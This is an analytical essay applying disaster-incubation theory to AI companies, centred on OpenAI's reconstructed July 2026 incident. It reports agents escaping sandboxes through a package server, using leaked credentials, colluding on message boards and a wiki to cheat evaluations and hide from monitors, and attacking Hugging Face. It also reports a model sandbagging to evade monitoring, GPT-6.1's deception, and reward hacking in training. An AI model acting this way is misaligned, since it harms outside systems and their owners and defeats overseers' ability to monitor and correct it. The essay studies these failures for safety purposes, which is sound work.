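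They expect accidents and misuse, and want governments to prepare by building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of the defences they favour are outside the AI model. For instance, a model can't easily detect that an email it has been asked to write is part of a fraud, so they would put more effort into the filters and security tools that protect the recipient. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because this would create single points of failure.

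The treatment of distressed users by chatbots fits their account well. Platformer describes a study in which the evaluation group Transluce tested several generations of chatbots with almost 700,000 simulated users in distress. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% or 3% of cases, and current ones never did. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, against about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Press attention and lawsuits over users' suicides came between the older models and the current ones, and Platformer attributes the improvement to the threat of lawsuits. This is ordinary resilience, but it was slow and uneven. Grok 4.5, a current rival, still reinforced delusions 36% of the time. The correction also came after people had died, so the same process would offer little protection against a hazard whose first serious accident was a catastrophe.

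Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) with forecasters who expect superhuman AI within years. In it, they agreed that "strong AGI" would fall outside their theory of AI as a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Strong AGI means, roughly, AI that could take over human intellectual work of all kinds. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems must not control critical systems.

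This test comes late, since there may be little of the incubation period left in which to change course once somebody has deployed such a system. Their reasoning also implies an earlier sign, serious harm from systems that had not gone through gradual adoption. The July break-in partly fits that description, because the agents did their damage during a test inside OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had a chance to be cautious. Companies that automate their own research would also skip gradual adoption, since the laboratory that builds a model is its first user and can adopt it immediately. On the other hand, the damage was limited, and Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

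### Whether awareness protects

Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk does not stop an organization drifting towards it while the pressures that cause the drift remain. They note that for some AI companies, talking about safety is part of their commercial identity. They admit that their claim is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

The employee letter gives them some support. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. The signatories asked a government for help, which they would not have needed to do if they believed that awareness was enough. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman likewise argued for limits on superintelligence while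 calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November.

The break-in is a stronger example. Researchers had worried for years about AI systems escaping control, and OpenAI had safeguards on its public products that it believes would have prevented the incident. But an employee told Booth that models being evaluated ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default, and that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Almost everyone at OpenAI presumably knew of the general danger, but that knowledge did not protect the place where the danger arose. Turner's theory is mostly about such places.

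So awareness is not sufficient, but the reply is also incomplete. OpenAI did slow down alone, while Anthropic was insisting that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The pressure to keep going was evidently weak enough for a company to resist for a few weeks.

Telling learning from drift requires looking at how a company behaves over several releases. Barkett and colleagues' test is whether policy revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. They predict that a learning company's thresholds will get stricter or more precise, while a drifting company will loosen its language and entrench clauses that allow it to match a rival's lower standards. OpenAI's changes in August followed safety findings closely, which favours learning, but its motives were probably mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety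 nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. OpenAI was also rewriting the safety framework that had triggered the Astra delay, and the direction of that revision would be further evidence of learning or drift.

A company that is learning should also keep its baseline fixed, and the record on Astra is worrying. OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that in tests designed to evade monitoring it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI released it anyway, weeks after making reasoning monitoring a central part of its response to the break-in. The company disclosed the problem and has other safeguards, so this may have been a reasonable judgment. But NASA's acceptance of the first eroded O-ring was also a documented judgment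 that relied on a backup. If OpenAI measures later models against Astra rather than Sol, it will have accepted the reduced ability to monitor reasoning as normal.

Another difference is whether a company makes safety a condition of continuing its work. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. For now, OpenAI describes full safety cases, the rigorous arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star".

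Outsiders should also be able to see whether a company is learning, and OpenAI has allowed more scrutiny than the law requires. It gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, access to information about the break-in, and they published a 91-page report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how it began hosting outside assessors in November. But OpenAI could have kept the break-in quiet, because state laws in California and New York require disclosure only of incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that an earlier version would have covered the break-in and that OpenAI was among those who lobbied before the state weakened it. A company can defend its right to conceal accidents and still learn from them, but outsiders cannot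 check whether it has learned from the ones it conceals.

The strongest evidence for this view would be a company showing restraint when doing so hurts its business. Most of the corrections of 2026 followed an embarrassing incident, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is more impressive because it followed an internal test. However, Gangwar (2026) observes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month. Its customers therefore already had new products to use. Withholding a model for months while a rival was ahead would be much harder to reconcile with drift.

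## The view that attention is on the wrong hazard

The arguments for drift and for learning are mostly about powerful models that hack, deceive or escape. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such worries distract from ordinary AI products that people already use. They agree that the AI industry shows the conditions that came before past disasters, but they see the danger in settings like hospitals, cars and public services, where a model is one part of a larger system of people, rules and machines.

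Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the American car industry. Nader argued that the design of cars was also hurting people, for instance by letting passengers hit the inside of the car after a collision, while carmakers blamed crashes on drivers and roads. The AUC in their title, or "area under the curve", is a score for how well a model sorts things into categories, such as harmful and harmless text. On this view, a system that hurts people is unsafe however well its model scores.

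### Hazards that somebody already knew about

Kroll and colleagues attribute Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger to hazards that people knew about beforehand but did not act on, for organizational, political and financial reasons, rather than to chance. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from such cases. Organizations underestimate risks, often because nobody combines what separate teams know. Incentives favour growth over safety. Constant haste reduces safety margins. Employees keep bad news to themselves. Parts that each work correctly can still be dangerous in combination. When something goes wrong, designers and managers blame whoever was operating the system.

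Silicon Valley Bank is their clearest example of unwelcome news. The bank's risk department found in a test that rising interest rates would lower the value of its bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

One of their AI examples is a model that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less than others on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Another example is the Uber test car that killed a person with a bicycle in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognize the victim, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself. People are bad at this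 because their attention fades when they are not in control.

The hospital case fits Turner's account better than it fits the claim that people knew about the hazards. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but missed it because it was in a measure that looked neutral. In Turner's terms, they misread the hazard. At Silicon Valley Bank, staff had a correct warning and explained it away. Kroll and colleagues list the hospital model under poor perception of risk and the bank under suppressed bad news, so their six lessons cover both hazards that people missed and hazards that people knew about.

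Their evidence that the six conditions exist throughout the AI industry is also uneven. They cite Meta as an example of hidden bad news, because a senior executive there named her conference room "Only Good News" and, according to the former employee Frances Haugen, the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. This evidence concerns a social media business some years ago. They say workers in the industry will recognize the conditions, which may well be true, but they offer little evidence from inside the companies that build frontier models.

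### The same model of disaster with a different hazard

Kroll and colleagues explicitly accept the idea of incubation, citing Turner for the point that disasters often develop over long periods. They recommend that AI organizations treat anomalies and near misses as information about the state of the whole system. But they "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", along with questions of risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these draw attention away from how real systems fail.

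This follows from their view that safety belongs to a whole system in use and never to a model alone. Training a model to behave as its developers intend, or attacking it to find flaws, improves a component. That may be worthwhile, but it can also make things worse, as when a more accurate face-recognition model makes surveillance more effective. They also object that treating AI as a wholly new kind of danger puts the people who build the models in charge of judging them and leaves out experts who have studied accidents for decades.

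Turner's definition of a disaster raises a difficulty for this view. He meant an event concentrated in time and space, whereas a model that underrates patients' needs causes harm over years and across many clinics. That harm may be a grave injustice without being a disaster in his sense. Kroll and colleagues use the broader term "loss", from safety engineering, which covers any outcome that a system's designers have undertaken to prevent. A loss of control over AI would fit Turner's definition much more closely, but none has happened yet. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a disaster.

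They also disagree about which hazard is the decoy, Turner's term for a problem that absorbs attention while another develops. Kroll and colleagues don't use the word, but their complaint is in effect that speculation about superhuman AI occupies researchers and officials while deployed systems injure people who have little power to object. Conversely, someone worried about loss of control can argue that a company that reduces biased or offensive answers may conclude that it is handling safety while its models become harder to control.

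Neither side can settle the matter by proving that its own hazard is real. The shuttle's faulty parachutes were a real problem, but work on them took time that was needed for work on the O-rings.

### How OpenAI released a model that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, offers a closer look at what a company was paying attention to. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the measures it already rewarded in training. According to the company's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, in check.

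Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many versions of the update and tested the best few on some of its users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

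The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI reported that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, although some expert testers disliked the change in tone and some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss this very problem. By OpenAI's account, people noted a warning without appreciating it, which is common in Turner's cases. But if the employees are right, some staff had correctly identified the fault before the release, and the company overruled them or did not listen.

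Either way, the testers had only their judgment to set against favourable results. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The trial with users could not fill that gap, because people may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, so sycophancy could have raised the very measure that counted in HH's favour. Like Challenger's engineers, the testers bore the burden of proof and lacked the data to meet it.

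Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless an organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Their example is the "error budget", a limit that companies running large websites often set on how much a service may fail. If failures exceed the limit, the engineers can delay new features, and a manager who wants to override them has to meet a deliberately demanding requirement to explain why. OpenAI had made no comparable promise to the people who checked ChatGPT's tone.

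OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

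OpenAI quickly removed the version people were mocking, but replaced it with an earlier one, GG, from late March. Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was among them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August, so the same fault remained in a less conspicuous form for months.

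In its review, OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" and accepted that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It also admitted that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less rigorously than the safety risks it formally tracked. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and for the most advanced models the company also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also tested for deception, but had used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. It promised to let behavioural problems block future releases, even based on testers' impressions.

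This is good evidence that OpenAI gave some hazards much more formal attention than others. Its monitoring of conversations had a similar gap. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of suicidal thinking or mental distress.

It is weaker evidence that worries about advanced AI served as a decoy. Neither account shows that testing for biological weapons took people away from work on sycophancy. OpenAI based its release decision on figures for what users liked and how often they returned, so commercial success is a likelier distraction, though not a decoy in Turner's sense, since nobody regarded it as a hazard. In 2021 a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models", which pursue human approval above everything else, and in 2022 Anthropic, whose founders were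 worried about advanced AI, developed a test for sycophancy. Research of the kind that Kroll and colleagues distrust had therefore produced a tool that would have been useful to OpenAI.

People at OpenAI had also seen the danger to vulnerable users long before. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 Replika, an app for creating artificial friends, was using one of the company's models, and many users fell in love with their companions. Krueger tested the model on questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed answers. Employees argued about it in memos and messages. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content, which addressed only part of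 the concern.

More warnings arrived shortly before HH. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That result can't establish whether heavy use caused these outcomes or people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more. The emails, the study and the complaints about flattery were related, but OpenAI seems to have connected them only after the withdrawal.

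### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by late November the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

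In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The suits concern GPT-4o generally, not just the few days when HH was available, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. A trial is probably some way off, since Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers on 4 August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

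Meanwhile the number of suits has grown. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day, and their lawyers expect these to join the coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought one of the four, says it is over the death of a 15-year-old. Later in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

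These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes its liability. In a separate federal case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lord Robens said something similar after Aberfan, though he was talking about a hazard that people had reported to his organization, not one person's intentions. In the suicide cases, what OpenAI's staff knew about the general danger is likely to matter more.

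### The strike on a school in Minab

A much deadlier event may support the case against deployed systems. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but military systems were not connected and the note went unseen, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, however, senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency".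 An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also blamed reliance on Maven and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether officers took it from an older list, as a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) suggests. Kroll and colleagues would probably reject the choice between blaming people and blaming software, since the speed of the software may have left people less time to check.

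### Whether anyone can identify a decoy in advance

Turner identified decoys with hindsight. His model can't rank two hazards before a disaster because that requires estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it could do, which the model doesn't provide.

It does suggest checking, among other things, whether attention to one hazard comes at the expense of the other. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems block a release, and it kept its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, which it had mostly just tracked in its early 2025 tests. This suggests a company can pay attention to more hazards without neglecting those it already watches, although a small safety team might still have to choose.

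The hazards may also have a common cause. The shuttle's parachutes and O-rings were separate parts, so work on one did not make the other safer. Flattery and cheating on tests are more closely related, because both can be forms of reward hacking, in which a model wins approval or a passing score without doing what its developers wanted. The state lawsuits also treat the hazards together. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits cite the break-in at Hugging Face alongside harm to children, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

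This connection is a reason not to dismiss either hazard, and it makes a blanket rejection of risk "from AI" hard to defend. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of one of its own models "Critical", so the danger no longer depended on a future invention. Unlike a faulty valve, an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions can also defeat safeguards elsewhere in the system. Kroll and colleagues could accept this and keep most of their argument, because the agents reached Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI was not monitoring by default, and better training of the model would have fixed only part of that setup.

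## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The closest a frontier company has come to the inquiry reports Turner used is OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Together they give the dates of most of the warnings that OpenAI's staff received.

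The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computer cut off from the internet. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face with the help of credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

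OpenAI is also the main source on its own staff's decisions. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, but the agreed scope of their study left out the earlier incidents in training and how the company handled them.

### Notes from one agent to another

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. Nobody seems to have known about it at the time, and OpenAI probably found it while reconstructing events. This is the simplest of Turner's information failures, a warning completely unknown to the people who needed it.

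On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After reasoning about it at length, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data. It worked out that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them shared credentials.

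A request for a missing file does no damage, but this one contradicted an assumption OpenAI was relying on, that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate.

An internal team was the first group known to have noticed the agents' behaviour. Around 26 May, the day agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, the team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. Neither of OpenAI's documents identifies the team or explains how the team interpreted the discovery and whom it told. If the team thought the behaviour unimportant, it noticed a warning but did not appreciate its significance. If the team reported the behaviour and a manager took it no further, the failure was in passing bad news upwards.

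Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research project found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The agents used those users' accounts to create a repository, or storage space, on Hugging Face and to run a small program there that relayed the agents' web requests. OpenAI reports no evidence that this was connected to the break-in, and there is no sign that its staff knew about it when it happened.

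### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for ways into its machines. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and, according to OpenAI's technical report, connected it with agents that were using Artifactory as "an improvised message board and a network pivot", or stepping stone to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

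This missed warning is the hardest to excuse because the responders had apparently found the right explanation and considered it tolerable. Turner would have counted that as underrating a danger. OpenAI has not given the staff's reasons, but an alert about hacking may have seemed fully explained once they traced it to ExploitGym, which asks agents to hack. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator accounts that agents had created the day before, since OpenAI dates the discovery of those accounts to 5 July.

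Another possible explanation is Turner's problem of information that fits no existing category. In its plan for handling future incidents, OpenAI wrote that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security engineers are trained to look for intruders or faulty machines, and the agents were neither. An alignment researcher might have been alarmed that agents meant to work separately were cooperating, but the alert came from a security tool, so it presumably went to security staff.

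### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had identified. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

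The staff classified the event as a software fault, and as a response to one, theirs was quick and competent. But they closed one way out and returned the agents to the same test, where the agents had the same reasons to look for another. OpenAI concedes in its summary that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood" at this stage.

By then at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, the team in late May and the on-call staff in June. The leaders responsible for the July response knew that Artifactory had been under hostile control but, by the company's account, did not know that the board existed. The case matches Turner's model most closely here, because different people held pieces of information that nobody put together. Combined, they would have shown that agents were cooperating across supposedly separate tasks, getting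 online and taking over a server.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regards this as the most alarming failure of the affair. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he adds that the company seems to have resumed testing without asking how so many separate agents had learned of the same exploit. The damaged server was reason enough to ask, even without a report from the late-May team.

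Early on 8 July the agents were online again, and within a day they had a new message board. OpenAI points out that the agents came from a model it had been training while the first board existed.

### The break-in and its discovery

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the new board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part. A few declined, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical".

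The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues explain that most of the agents had already found a way to generate answers to the test and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI later established that its scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not raise their scores.

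Nobody at OpenAI knew about any of this. The company had AI monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

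Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in a blog post that mentioned "tens of thousands of automated actions". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By then OpenAI had the public description of an automated attack and knew privately about an agent takeover two weeks earlier. In retrospect, these facts together suggest a connection, but many criminals also automate their attacks.

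The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came at about five in the morning in San Francisco on Sunday 19 July, and flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after it was attacked, and OpenAI announced the following day that it was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI took a week to discover the breach, and notes that a similar delay could be far more serious if the target were a bank or a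 hospital.

### The employees' emails and the German wiki

OpenAI had also received a more general warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say no further security measures followed. According to a summary in The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

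This warning did reach senior managers, so it was not one of the communication failures on Turner's list. The employees had not predicted a break-in, but they had identified the monitoring gap that later let one go unnoticed. Turner's model still applies if the managers underestimated the gap. But if they understood it and put the release date first, the episode is closer to what Barkett and colleagues call production pressure, and better communication would not have helped.

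Another warning was the activity of OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned wiki about programming. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the agents spent about two months there exchanging tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers inferred from this that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

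OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it learned of the wiki.

If the researchers' inference is correct, somebody at OpenAI knew in June that agents would take over a shared system to help one another cheat. On 27 June, on-call staff found agents doing much the same thing with Artifactory. Anyone who knew about both incidents would have found it hard to dismiss either as a curiosity. OpenAI has since described the wiki episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, which may be accurate but also means that it placed a new event in an existing category.

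OpenAI also disregarded outsiders' complaints at first, according to independent security researchers who told the New York Times that they had found ways to read employees' internal communications. Those flaws were unrelated to rogue agents, but the company's reaction is the one Turner described.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's training seems to have added to the hazard, much as fresh waste did at Aberfan. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

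After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed the surrounding computer systems during the training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack. They often began to probe when their usual tools were missing or broken. Axios took these findings as evidence that the company may have inadvertently reinforced some of the conduct that led to the incident.

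OpenAI also measured unauthorized communication between agents during one of those runs. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so tracking only the total would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share.

These findings make the inaction in late May look more serious. The agents had a message board and a way onto the internet while OpenAI was still training the model, so an early halt might have limited what the model learned as well as what it could reach. It is uncertain how much difference this would have made. OpenAI says reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, and nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to find out.

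### "A common problem" and "an outlier scenario"

OpenAI's technical report describes what went wrong as reward hacking, "a common problem in training and evaluations" that it says occurs in all current frontier language models. It also calls the break-in "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals.

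Both descriptions can be true, since a common fault may cause serious harm only in unusual circumstances. Most movements on colliery tips, for example, never reached a village. But OpenAI's own figures make the circumstances look fairly ordinary.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. The May incidents also began with tasks that agents could not complete as intended. OpenAI admits that it struggles to keep such tasks out of training runs that large. The company wanted persistent agents, and it gave some far more computing power for reasoning than its public products allow. Agents had been leaving each other messages since mid-May.

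The three conditions were also related. Three independent conditions that each hold in one run out of ten will all hold in one run out of a thousand, but if the first tends to produce the other two, all three may hold in nearly one run out of ten. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for help, and being allowed to reason at length gave it time to find the board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

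Mowshowitz objects to the word "outlier" for this reason. He argues that the conditions caused one another and that developers will never remove every impossible task, so a plan for keeping models aligned has to work despite such mistakes.

The outcome can fairly be called an "outlier", since OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of AI agents mounted an attack without authorization. The behaviour that led to it was much less unusual, since agents had also organized themselves on Artifactory in May and June and on the German wiki. The use of Hugging Face accounts in May also makes the break-in look less like a freak event, because if the two episodes really were unconnected, two separate groups of agents used other people's credentials on the same site.

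An organization that held both beliefs could discount almost any warning, because it would see the minor cases as too familiar to be alarming and the major one as too rare to happen again. OpenAI did not reach that conclusion in August, when it was halting training and extending its monitoring. But an engineer who thought this way in June would have had little reason to stop the evaluation. The label "reward hacking" could have had the same effect as the Coal Board's "tailings run". The public record does not show whether anyone at OpenAI classed the message board as reward hacking before July.

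### The case for the responders

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary. In the report it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it wrote that they "should" have, and it listed weaknesses in how it escalated warnings among the causes of the incident. Mowshowitz was troubled by the milder "could", but that wording can be defended.

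OpenAI's record here is better than the Coal Board's. Responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. They traced the first to its source within the company and disconnected the server on the day of the second. The agents then escaped through a different flaw, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

Turner's warning about hindsight applies here, because a chronology written afterwards also leaves out the warnings that led nowhere. OpenAI runs an enormous number of training tasks, and its staff may have looked into dozens of strange files and suspicious scans during those weeks. If nearly all of them were harmless, letting one evaluation continue was an ordinary decision.

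The harm was also limited. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Hugging Face had to rebuild its security and lost some private code, but the attack injured nobody and did not threaten society in the way Turner's definition of a disaster requires.

The argument from hindsight works well for the first notes in May, when a request for protein data could have meant almost anything, but less well for 27 June. If OpenAI's technical report accurately describes what the responders understood at the time, they knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and reaching other machines. That was enough to recognize that the isolation had failed, even without knowing about Hugging Face. The company deserves only part of the credit for the limited harm, which also depended on what the agents happened to be looking for. They were trying to find out how a scorer worked, and the same access would have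 been useful for much worse purposes.

### How far the case shows incubation

Nearly ten weeks passed between the first note on the message board and the alert that exposed the agents. During that time, events accumulated that contradicted OpenAI's belief in its sandboxes, and the people who saw them missed or underrated their importance. This fits Turner's description of an incubation period inside one company, though it was shorter than Aberfan's, which lasted years.

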